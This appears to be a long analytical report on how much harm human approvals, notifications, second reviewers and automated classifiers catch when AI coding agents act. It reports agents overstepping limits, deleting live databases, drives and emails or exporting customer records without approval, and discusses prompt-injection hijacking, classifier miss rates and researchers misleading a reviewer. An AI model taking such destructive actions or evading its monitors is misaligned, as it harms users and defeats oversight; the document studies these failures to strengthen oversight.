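Here *q* is the chance that the agent has made an error since the last check, *d* is the chance that the person notices it, *s* is the time saved by finding it now instead of at the end, and *c* is the time the check takes. Suppose a task has 30 steps of 20 seconds each, and the agent has a 2% chance of an error at each step. By the halfway point, the chance of an error is 26%. Finding it then saves repeating the last 15 steps, which would take five minutes. If the person always notices the error, the check saves 78 seconds on average, so it is worth making if it takes 30 seconds. If the person notices only half of the errors, it saves 39 seconds on average and is barely worth making.

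With a better agent that errs on only 0.5% of steps, the same check saves at most 22 seconds and is no longer worthwhile. A company that schedules checks only to save time will schedule fewer of them as its agents improve. That makes sense when the only harm from an error is repeated work, but some errors do far more damage. The time savings that Zhou and colleagues report also don't measure how many harmful actions intermediate checks would catch.

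The same formula can include damage if *s* covers everything the company would lose. Suppose a deletion has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying a database that would take 200 hours to rebuild. Even if the engineer notices only half of such mistakes, checking just before the deletion saves an average of six minutes, far more than the 30 seconds the check takes. Checking just after the deletion would save none of the 200 hours.

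## What does a notification alone catch?

Under notification-only approval, an action goes ahead unless the engineer objects, so she can prevent harm only if she reads the notice in time, recognises the danger and manages to stop the action. Engineers probably don't read many notices in time. In a randomised trial, clinicians acted on 42% of alerts that interrupted them but only 4% of alerts that appeared in a panel on the screen without interrupting. If engineers treat notices the same way, notification catches roughly 1% to 6% of harmful actions. A long pause before each action could raise that share considerably.

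### Receipts, live feeds and veto windows

Some notifications arrive only after the agent has acted. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs nearby. Operator bought a dozen for about $31. He would learn of the purchase from a receipt, but by then he could only try to cancel it.

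A live feed lets the person watch the work and interrupt it. If the company's agent is deleting sixty files one at a time and the engineer stops it after the tenth, she saves the other fifty. If it deletes them all with one command, the deletion will be finished by the time she reads about it.

The ten-minute pause before a restart in the earlier example was a veto window, a set time in which someone can object before the agent acts. A veto window can prevent even irreversible harm, because the notice arrives before the action.

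### Nine seconds and one hour

For notices, it helps to split the share of harmful actions noticed into two parts:

**catch rate = coverage × share read in time × share recognised × share stopped**

The agent can send a notice about everything it does, so coverage can be 100%. "In time" means early enough for the engineer to respond before the harm is final.

Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent from Cursor that deleted a live database and its backups at a firm called PocketOS in about nine seconds. Suppose the company's agent does the same and notifies the engineer as the deletion begins. If she checks her messages every two hours, she has a one in 800 chance of looking during those nine seconds. Even then she would have to read the notice, understand it and stop the agent before the time ran out, so the notification would catch practically none of these deletions.

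Now suppose the agent waits an hour before deleting anything. The following inputs are assumptions, not measurements. The engineer still checks every two hours, at times unrelated to what the agent is doing. She needs five minutes to read her notices and respond. She recognises half of the harmful actions she reads about, and her attempt to stop the agent works nine times in ten. Then:

share read in time = (60 − 5) / 120 = 46%

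catch rate = 0.46 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 21%

| Time before the harm is final | Share read in time | Catch rate if she recognises half | Catch rate if she recognises 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine seconds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ten minutes | 4% | 2% | 0.5% |
| One hour | 46% | 21% | 6% |
| Three hours | 100% | 45% | 12% |

The last column uses the refusal rate of Anthropic's testers and may be more accurate for this engineer. At 200 notices a day, about 50 will be waiting each time she checks, so if she reads them in five minutes, she has about six seconds for each. The table also assumes that she is at work. If the agent acts at all hours and she works 40 hours a week, she will be away for about three-quarters of the one-hour windows, and the 21% falls to about 5%.

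A veto window may save less time than a company expects. During the day, this engineer would answer a blocking prompt after an hour on average, and a one-hour window also delays every action by an hour. If she can approve actions early, the window's average delay falls to 45 minutes. The window saves the most time at night, when a blocked action would wait until morning, but nobody is there to object then.

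After a notification, the time left to undo an action depends on when the damage becomes permanent. If the storage system keeps deleted files, that may be days after a nine-second deletion. But the user can recover files only if the action leaves a way to do so. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's cache when it deleted an entire section of the user's drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

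A delay helps only if someone looks at what is waiting. An attacker got into the dashboard of a cryptocurrency trading agent and used deceptive instructions to make it move funds. The instructions waited in a queue, but nobody saw them until about $106,200 had left the wallet.

### Alerts that interrupt and alerts that don't

Hospitals have compared notices people can ignore with ones they must at least dismiss. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, ran a randomised trial at neurology clinics in Tennessee. Software estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days and flagged 596 of 7,732 visits. In about half the flagged visits, chosen at random, an alert opened on the clinician's screen. In the others, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in the panel that summarises the patient's record,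 and the clinician could hover over them to see the full alert.

| | Interrupting alert (289 visits) | Non-interrupting alert (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to assess the patient's risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician recorded an assessment in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The rates in the first result differ about elevenfold, or sixfold if only recorded assessments count. Walsh and colleagues call this an 18-fold difference in rates, but 18 is the ratio of the odds. The sixfold figure is safer, because nearly half of the clinicians who chose to assess a patient after an interrupting alert left no record of doing so. Some may have asked the questions without writing anything down, while others may have clicked just to close the window.

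A year earlier, when the same clinics had neither alert, clinicians recorded an assessment in 8% of visits by patients at similar risk. The comparison between years is not randomised, so it doesn't show that the quiet alert made things worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

The trial measured only whether clinicians responded to the alerts, so it doesn't show whether they caught a danger. The software's average risk estimate implied about 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients in the following month, but the hospital's records showed none. Either the software greatly overestimated the risk or the records missed some attempts. Clinicians who ignored the alerts may therefore have missed little. They might have responded more often to a quiet alert about an obvious emergency.

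Evidence from other clinics also favours interruption, but it is weaker. Chen, Cutrona and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, studied reminders to ask cancer patients about smoking. Of the screenings that staff marked as complete, about 85% came through interrupting alerts and 15% through non-interrupting ones. These percentages don't show how often staff responded to each type of alert. The interrupting alert also had an advantage, because it appeared when someone opened the patient's record and came back ten minutes after being postponed.

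Interrupting staff again led to more clicks than finished work. They marked the screening complete in 55% of the visits where an alert appeared, but entered the results in only 32%. The alert interrupted them an average of 2.7 times for each completion.

Some non-interrupting alerts go to an inbox instead, much as an agent's notices do. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* reports mixed results from studies of whether these alerts work. The 4% in the suicide trial is therefore not a general response rate for non-interrupting alerts. A message that stays in an inbox until someone opens it may work better than a few words in a crowded panel.

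### What nurses do with needless alarms

A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a measurement such as a patient's heart rate or oxygen level leaves a set range. The alarm tells a nurse outside the room about something already happening, and she has to decide whether to go and look. Usually she doesn't need to. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) found that the share of alarms that called for attention or treatment ranged from less than 1% to 36% across hospital studies.

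One of those studies, by Bonafide and colleagues in 2015, recorded 5,070 alarms over 210 hours of monitoring at a children's hospital, or about 24 an hour for each patient. Only 13% of the alarms in intensive care and 1% of those on an ordinary ward required action. In both units, nurses took longer to respond when there had been more needless alarms in the previous two hours.

The review found only one other study that tested whether the number of alarms affects response times. On an adult ward, nurses took an average of 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms, compared with 42 to 45 seconds for other patients. But that study found no link between false alarms and slower responses. Neither study was an experiment, so the slower responses may partly reflect busier periods or sicker patients.

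Bonafide and colleagues filmed another 551 hours of care in a study published in 2017. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms, about one in 235, called for action, and that nurses took an average of 10.4 minutes to respond. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, puts the average at seven minutes and adds that nurses responded slightly more slowly with each hour of their shift.

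But nurses answered the 50 important alarms in less than a minute on average. Bonafide took this as a sign that the nurses were very good at predicting which alarms mattered. A slow average response is therefore weak evidence that nurses miss emergencies, just as a high override rate is weak evidence that doctors miss dangerous prescriptions.

The nurses responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, where the alarm identified the danger. They also responded faster when they had already answered an alarm for the same patient. An engineer would struggle to sort an agent's notices that well, because a notice that the agent has deleted 40 files looks the same whether the files were rubbish or the company's tax records. Even a one-minute response would be too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

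Sending fewer notices can also have a downside. In a randomised trial included in the review, a hospital lowered the oxygen level that set off an alarm from 90% to 85%. Alarms fell by 61%, but the incidence of low oxygen lasting more than a minute rose from 2% to 6%.

### Who watches a live feed

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy shows how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

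Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for trouble, perhaps with better instincts for when to step in. It acknowledges in a footnote that these users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input. In that case, they interrupt more because there is more to correct. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded more modestly that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

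The data can't settle this, because Anthropic counted the turns that people interrupted but not the turns that they should have interrupted. Suppose new users' agents go wrong in 10% of turns, and the users interrupt half of those. If experienced users' agents also go wrong in 10% of turns, interrupting 9% means that they catch nine errors in ten. If their agents go wrong in 18% of turns, they catch only half, the same as beginners. (These error rates are invented.)

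Even this calculation counts every interruption as correcting an error, but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been unusually attentive from the start. And the interruption rates cover all interactive sessions, including those where users approved actions by hand, so they don't isolate users who relied on a live feed.

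More interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period.

The length of a turn limits what a watcher can do. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so someone who looks away for a minute can easily miss a whole turn. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, and few people are likely to watch a screen closely for that long.

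### Getting control back too late

Wang and colleagues classified 695 incidents from two public databases to see how agents fail the people around them. In 60 incidents, someone could see that something was wrong but had no real opportunity to stop it before it took effect. This happened in 54 of the 242 incidents in which the agent led the work (22%), but in only six of the 453 in which the user took part in each step (1%).

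In one case, a request that looked like routine administration led a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records. No one had to approve the export, and the system logged it only after the data had left. Someone who read the log promptly would have learned of the leak sooner but could not have prevented it.

Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe publicly reported incidents, not how often such failures happen. The 22% may be too high for agent failures in general, because cases where a person stops an agent in time rarely make the news. The comparison between the two groups is also partly a comparison between newer and older systems.

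In another 42 incidents, someone tried and failed to stop the system or hand the task to a person. The safety researcher whose agent kept deleting her inbox couldn't stop it from her phone. By the time she got to her computer and shut down the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. A company that sends notices to people's phones should check that they can also stop the agent from their phones. The assumption that stopping works nine times in ten needs testing too.

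### A rough estimate

No study has measured how many harmful actions people catch from an agent's notices, but the earlier results allow a rough estimate for notices sent after the fact. People who had to answer a prompt refused between 13.6% and 59.6% of the harmful requests they saw. In the suicide-screening trial, the quiet alert led to about one-sixth as many recorded assessments as the interrupting one. Six of the company's ten harmful actions are reversible. Multiplying these gives:

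low estimate = 0.136 × 1/6 × 0.6 = 1.4%

high estimate = 0.596 × 1/6 × 0.6 = 6%

At these rates, the engineer would catch one harmful action every two to seven weeks.

The one-sixth is the weakest input because it comes from one trial in which clinicians recorded only 11 assessments after the quiet alert, and most of the alerts were probably needless. Engineers might do better with notices that clearly name a serious danger, as nurses did with alarms for lethal heart rhythms. But the calculation also assumes that when the engineer recognises a reversible action, she always undoes it before it does any damage, which is optimistic for someone who checks her messages every two hours.

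## What makes an approval catch more?

A company can try to catch more harmful actions by adding a second person, adding an automated reviewer, asking people to make fewer and larger decisions, or showing them better information. The evidence is strongest for the automated reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, testers alone stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while testers and an automated classifier together stopped 89.6%. A second person can help a lot, but only if the two people work separately and both feel responsible. Better information also helps, although the most promising display has so far been tested on a language model, not on people. There is good evidence that people pay attention when making larger decisions, but none that they catch more harm.

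### A second person

Suppose an engineer catches 70% of the harmful actions she reviews. If a colleague is equally good and his misses are unrelated to hers, he misses 30% of the 30% she missed. Together they miss 9% and catch 91%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, uses this calculation to explain why hospitals and airports often have two people check the same thing.

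As with a plant's safeguards, the two miss rates can be multiplied only if the misses are independent. Two people can tend to miss the same actions even if they never speak, because some harmful actions are harder to recognise than others. Suppose half of the harmful actions are obvious and each person notices 90% of them, while the other half look routine and each person notices only 10%. Each person catches 50% overall, so the pair would catch 75% if their misses were independent across all harmful actions. If their misses are independent only within each half, the pair catches 99% of the obvious actions and 19% of the routine-looking ones, or 59% overall.

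Sharing a check can also make people less careful, which psychologists call social loafing. Dietlind Cymek tested this in two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Participants cross-checked an automated system, either alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. Those who had a partner and didn't expect to be assessed individually did fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer of the system's failures. Together, the two partners found no more failures than one person working alone.

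Reduced effort doesn't fully explain that result. If a person working alone would find half of the failures, and each person in a pair found 25% fewer (37.5%), the pair would together find 61%, provided their misses were independent. The partners probably tended to miss the same failures, unless people working alone were already finding about nine in ten.

The loafing disappeared when participants expected individual feedback, and pairs then did better than one person. A company that uses two approvers should therefore record their decisions separately and tell each approver how many harmful requests they individually caught.

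People can also loaf when their partner is a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to search images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others rechecked boards on which a robot had supposedly marked the defects. The marks were correct for the first 72 defects, but five of the last 24 had no mark. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and those working after the robot found 3.3.

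Both groups spent about the same time on each image, uncovered about the same share of it and reported trying hard. A log of how long someone spent on a request is therefore weak evidence that they read it attentively. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the groups were small and the difference would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance in a two-sided test.

Pairs did much better in Cymek's 2024 experiments. In the first, participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for a letter that appeared in a tenth of them. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs who couldn't see each other's answers found 71%, though they raised more false alarms (3.0 per 320 images, compared with 1.6). Within the pairs, the first member found 50% of the targets and the second found 46%. Completely independent misses would have given the pairs 73%, so their misses were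 close to independent.

In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from an accurate partner. These inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. But when the marks stopped in the last quarter of the session, they found about as many targets as people working alone, and the pairs still found 67%. So seeing a partner's answer doesn't always ruin a check, but these participants had nothing else to do. In an earlier study Cymek describes, people had several tasks, and the second inspectors checked much less once they had seen a reliable partner's ratings. An engineer who approves requests while writing code is in much the same position as those inspectors.

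Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook and colleagues had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. The nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In 3,296 of them, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the expected answer.

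These required checks had no detectable benefit. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Double-checks were optional for the other 1,577 doses. Nurses did one for 416 of them, and the odds of an error were 29% lower in those cases. People may check more carefully when a colleague has a reason for asking, but nurses who ask for checks may also be more careful to begin with.

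The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show how well independent checking works. Earlier research doesn't settle this either. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) found insufficient evidence that two checkers do better than one, and most of the comparisons it reviewed had not established whether the checks were independent. A hospital audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, linked double-checking to lower odds that an error was harmful, but this too is only an association.

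Staff may also skip most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation study, they performed a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check.

In Westbrook and colleagues' study, each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes. At that rate, double-checking all 1,000 of the company's weekly actions would take 107 hours, or nearly three full-time jobs. A second person is therefore practical only for a small number of dangerous actions. The second person should review the request without seeing the first person's answer, because otherwise they may approve it without checking it themselves.

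### An automated reviewer

Software can check every action, and Anthropic's experiment shows how much it adds to a person. The testers and the classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. The testers stopped six more, raising the total to 943, or 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the total would have been 1 − (0.110 × 0.864), or about 90.5%. The testers added less because they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier.

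But even full independence would have added only 1.5 percentage points, because the testers refused so few commands of any kind. A reviewer who independently caught 60% would have raised the total to about 96%. The company would therefore gain more from an attentive reviewer than from making an inattentive one more independent.

These totals assume that a refusal by either reviewer stops the command. If the person can overrule the classifier, a command stops only when both refuse it. In this experiment, that would have stopped 137 commands (13.0%), so the company would have lost nearly all the benefit of the classifier. People would probably be more careful after a warning that software had blocked the command, but doctors override most drug alerts, which is a reason not to rely on that extra care.

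Anthropic tried to stop the agent from influencing the classifier. According to Anthropic's engineering post, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it that a dangerous action is safe. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, because those could contain planted instructions. When Anthropic included all this material in a test, the classifier did worse.

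Trębacz and colleagues report similar results for the automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, which judges actions that would go outside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 such actions in their snapshot and refused the other seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

The reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, and 99.3% of invented cases in which planted instructions had hijacked the agent. The second figure covers only three types of attack, and falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious. The reviewer also accepted 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This shows that it would rarely get in users' way, but users approve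 harmful requests too.

Codex's reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, and Claude Code's classifier skips edits to project files. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead their reviewer into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a security guarantee.

### Letting the classifier choose what people see

A classifier can also decide which actions a person needs to review. Claude Code's works in two stages. A quick first stage is quick to flag anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first has flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the full system missed 17% of actions that went beyond the user's instructions and wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions. The first stage alone missed 6.6% and wrongly flagged 8.5%. Applied to the company's 1,000 actions, these rates would give:

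| | No classifier | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts a week | 1,000 | 93 | 12 |
| Harmful actions among them | 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Share of prompts that are harmful | 1% | 10% | 68% |
| Caught if the engineer refuses 13.6% of the harmful actions she sees | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Caught if she refuses 59.6% | 6.0 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

If the engineer is no more attentive than before, she will catch slightly fewer harmful actions with the classifier, because some never reach her. She will catch more only if she uses the time it saves to read the remaining prompts properly. At five minutes each, she could read all 12 in an hour. If she refused 13.6% of harmful requests when rushing through 1,000 prompts, but 59.6% when reading them properly, she would go from catching 1.4 harmful actions a week to catching 4.9.

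Yan's study is a reason not to assume this will happen. When a model cut the prompts from 18 to ten, participants spent about 12 seconds on each one instead of eight, but they blocked no more of the overreach. They may have taken longer partly because the model had removed the easy decisions. Going from 1,000 prompts to 12 is a much bigger change than going from 18 to ten, and nobody has tested it.

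The company could instead let the classifier's blocks stand without asking anyone. That would stop 8.3 harmful actions a week but also block four harmless ones. Asking the engineer to decide could let those four through, but if she refuses only 59.6% of the harmful ones, she also lets through three or four of those. Asking her is therefore worse unless the harmless actions are very valuable, especially since agents often find another way to do the work. Claude Code returns most blocks to the agent and falls back to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

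These estimates are uncertain because the two error rates come from different sets of actions. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. They came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. The 0.4% comes from 10,000 actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, and many of those actions were presumably trivial. The company's 1,000 actions are all consequential, so the classifier would probably flag a larger share of them. If it wrongly flagged 5%, the engineer would see about 58 prompts a week.

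Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since it published those rates. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, added synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks before the improvements and 7% after. Anthropic cautions that these aren't the miss rates for ordinary use.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history. The user knows what she meant, so she is the best person to catch such a mistake, but she isn't asked for approval when the classifier allows the action.

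### Fewer and larger decisions

People could also approve a whole plan instead of each action in it. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests they read plans more closely.

Users may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, though, and not because they detected harm. If they rejected plans only on taste, they would reject 39% of the harmful ones by chance. Many of those plans would then come back with a different design but the same danger. To calculate a catch rate, Anthropic would need to know which plans would have led to harm and whether the users' changes prevented it.

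A plan can also hide the harmful step. "Delete unused files to reduce the storage bill" is a sensible plan, but the agent may later decide that files someone needs are unused. The agent may also depart from the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

Approving plans instead of actions leaves more time for each approval. Suppose the company's 1,000 actions belong to 40 tasks, and the engineer has four hours a week for approvals. She can spend 14 seconds on each action or six minutes on each plan. If she notices 13.6% of harmful actions when she rushes, and 60% of the dangers a plan reveals, approving plans catches more as long as they reveal at least 23% of the harm (0.136 / 0.6). Nobody has measured how much of the harm plans reveal, and it probably varies a lot with how detailed they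 are.

People can also make larger decisions after the agent has worked out the details but before the changes take effect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that agents finish a logical unit of work and then present all its changes for review together. Zhong and colleagues built a file system in which the agent edits a temporary copy and a person reviews the accumulated changes before they reach the real files. The engineer could then see all sixty deletions in one list before anything was lost. This works for files, but an agent can't get a customer's reply to an email without sending it.

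Standing rules also let one decision cover many actions, but most of Yan's participants chose to be asked each time.

### Showing effects instead of commands

The text of a command may not reveal what it will do, as "python3 setup.py" showed. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes "make clean && make", a common instruction to remove temporary files and rebuild a program. Depending on a file in the project, this may delete only temporary files, or it may delete the program's source code and its history.

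Before anyone approves a command, the Caper system saves a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, runs the command there with the network disconnected, and records what happens. An approver then receives a short report of the files changed, the passwords read and the connections attempted. If the approver allows the command, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason for the refusal. In one case, the command "python3 scripts/check-deps.py" appeared to be a routine check of the other software a project needs, but the report showed that the script had read a file of passwords and tried to contact outside addresses.

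Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks under Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% under six other systems. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of these. Approvers that judged only the text could not tell the harmful and harmless versions apart, so they tended to block both.

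The approver in these tests was a language model. The results show that a report of effects contains the information needed to spot hidden harm, but people might not read it. The best evidence that people would benefit comes from Hossain and colleagues, whose participants approved less than half as many unsafe requests when the screen stated the consequence. However, the redesigned display of an agent's log made people more confident without helping them catch more errors. That display relied on the agent's own record of its work, whereas Caper observes the effects directly, so its report doesn't repeat an agent's mistaken belief about what it has done.

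Caper can't rehearse actions such as payments or emails, because it can only undo changes inside the sandbox. For these, the company could at least show the approver the facts that matter, such as the recipients, the attachments and the amount. For a deletion, it could show when someone last used the database and when the company last tested the backup. This information should come from the company's own systems, not from the agent.

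Wang and colleagues, who surveyed the approval features of 21 agent products, point to browser security warnings as a precedent. Most people ignored early versions. Designers then simplified the language, showed warnings less often and made the safe choice the default, and far more people heeded them. Because several things changed, this history doesn't show how much the wording alone would help.

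### Pauses and reasons

A prompt can also force people to slow down. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking a person to record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor her judgement. When the stakes are high, the prompt could ask what assumption her approval depends on. An engineer approving a deletion might write "we have a working backup", realise she doesn't know whether the backup works, and check.

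Mitchell and colleagues draw these proposals from research on other kinds of automation and AI assistance, and don't test them on people approving agents' actions. They acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. People may also give empty answers. Hospital doctors who must explain why they are overriding an alert often pick a meaningless reason to get past it, and the engineer could likewise paste "checked" into every box.

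Frequent pauses also take a lot of time. A ten-second delay on each of 1,000 prompts would add nearly three hours to the engineer's week, and she would probably look at something else during the delays. The same delay on 12 prompts would add two minutes. Pauses and written reasons are therefore more likely to be worthwhile once some other measure has removed most of the prompts.

### The dispute over routine approvals

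Anthropic and OpenAI want software to handle routine approvals, and practice has moved quickly in that direction. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that from version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode by default on every plan. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on individual and team plans.

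The companies argue that manual approval was already failing, and that a classifier that blocks most dangerous commands is safer than a person who no longer reads the prompts or has turned them off.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that approval works badly now, but they blame the design of agents. An agent's user has to do her own work, follow the agent's plan, judge each step and foresee its consequences, often from information that arrives faster than she can read. As she delegates more, she practises less and understands less of what is happening, so she is least prepared when something goes wrong. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". Developers may make the problem worse by training agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

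They want developers to treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's capabilities. Besides pauses and reasons, they propose measures such as enforced breaks, rotating reviewers, regular work without AI, planted errors to test attention, and approvers who don't benefit from approving quickly. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also reject the idea that better explanations will be enough, because people seldom study explanations closely and may trust a system more just because it offers them.

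The two sides partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require human judgement, so that people can save their attention for decisions that do. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens to the person once automated checks handle the rest. An engineer who sees 12 requests a week may think carefully about each one, or she may know too little about the agent's work to judge them. No experiment has followed people long enough to find out, or compared a redesigned approval process with a classifier.

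Wang and colleagues argue that models should assist people rather than decide for them. One of their arguments was that, as of April 2026, none of the 21 products they examined relied on a model alone to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. That argument is now largely out of date because auto mode has spread. Their other argument still holds. Some decisions depend on facts that only the user knows, and even a more capable model can't infer a fact that nobody has given it. The classifier's mistakes about consent involve decisions of this kind. Wang and colleagues propose letting low-risk actions run and asking the user about high-risk ones, which is compatible with using a classifier for the rest.

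Anthropic also sees a limit to its classifier, since it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, but a database's owner who reviews a few planned changes a week has more time, more knowledge and more to lose than those testers did.

To follow this advice, the company should choose the high-stakes actions by a fixed rule. If the classifier chose them, a person would still never review the dangerous actions it misclassified as safe. The rule might require both the classifier and the owner to approve every deletion of a live database and every bulk email to customers.

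Suppose such a rule covers all four of the irreversible harmful actions that the agent attempts each week. With a 17% miss rate, the classifier alone lets one through about every ten days. If the owner catches 60% of those, and her misses are independent of the classifier's, one gets through about every 26 days. If her misses overlap with the classifier's as much as the testers' did, she catches only about 23% of them, and one gets through about every 13 days.

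## How do the four kinds compare on the same work?

If the company relied on blocking pre-approval alone, it would probably catch about two of the ten harmful actions its agent attempts each week. Post-hoc sign-off would catch about one. Notices sent after the action, or reviews of a small random sample, would catch none in most weeks. These figures are rough, and how well people carry out an approval matters as much as its kind. Pre-approval could catch anywhere from 5% to 60% of the harm. The company can narrow that range with seeded tests, in which it plants harmless items that look harmful and counts how many its reviewers catch.

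### Estimates for the company's agent

Each estimate multiplies coverage, the share of harmful actions noticed, and the share stopped or undone in time. These are the inputs for the first two factors:

| Kind | Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking pre-approval | Coverage | 39% | 75% | 100% | Low and middle from agent users' settings (Anthropic); high assumed |
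| | Noticed | 13.6% | 30% | 60% | Low and high measured on agents (Anthropic, Yan); middle assumed |
| Post-hoc sign-off | Coverage | 58% | 58% | 58% | Measured on agents (Zhong and colleagues' damage reports) |
| | Noticed | 13.6% | 30% | 54% | Low and high measured on agents (Anthropic, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues); middle assumed |
| Sampled review | Coverage | 5% | 5% | 27% | Assumed |
| | Noticed | 17% | 50% | 50% | Low borrowed from radiology; the rest roughly as measured on agents (Hossain and colleagues, Yan) |
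| Notice after the action | Read in time | 17% | 17% | 17% | Borrowed from clinical alerts (Walsh and colleagues) |
| | Recognised | 13.6% | 30% | 60% | As for pre-approval |
| Notice an hour before | Read in time | 11% | 46% | 46% | Assumed; low if the agent also works nights and weekends |
| | Recognised | 13.6% | 30% | 60% | As for pre-approval |

The assumed 30% is about twice the rate of Anthropic's testers and half the rate of Yan's participants. The engineer's coverage of reversible harm is 27% if she uses most of her sample on risky actions.

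For the last factor, the estimates assume that a refusal always works, that an objection during the hour's notice works nine times in ten, and that the engineer undoes all the reversible harm she recognises after the event. The middle estimates are then:

- Blocking pre-approval: 0.75 × 0.30 × 1.00 = 23% of all ten harmful actions, or 2.3 a week.
- Post-hoc sign-off: 0.58 × 0.30 × 1.00 = 17% of the six reversible ones, or 1.0 a week.
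- Sampled review: 0.05 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 2.5% of the six, or 0.15 a week.
- Notice after the action: 0.17 × 0.30 × 1.00 = 5% of the six, or 0.3 a week.
- Notice an hour before: 0.46 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 12% of all ten, or 1.2 a week.

Each cell below gives the low, middle and high estimates, except in the last column, which uses only the middle one.

| Kind | Irreversible actions caught | Reversible actions caught | All harmful actions caught | Reviewer's time per catch |
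|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking pre-approval | 5 / 23 / 60% | 5 / 23 / 60% | 5 / 23 / 60% | 1.5 hours |
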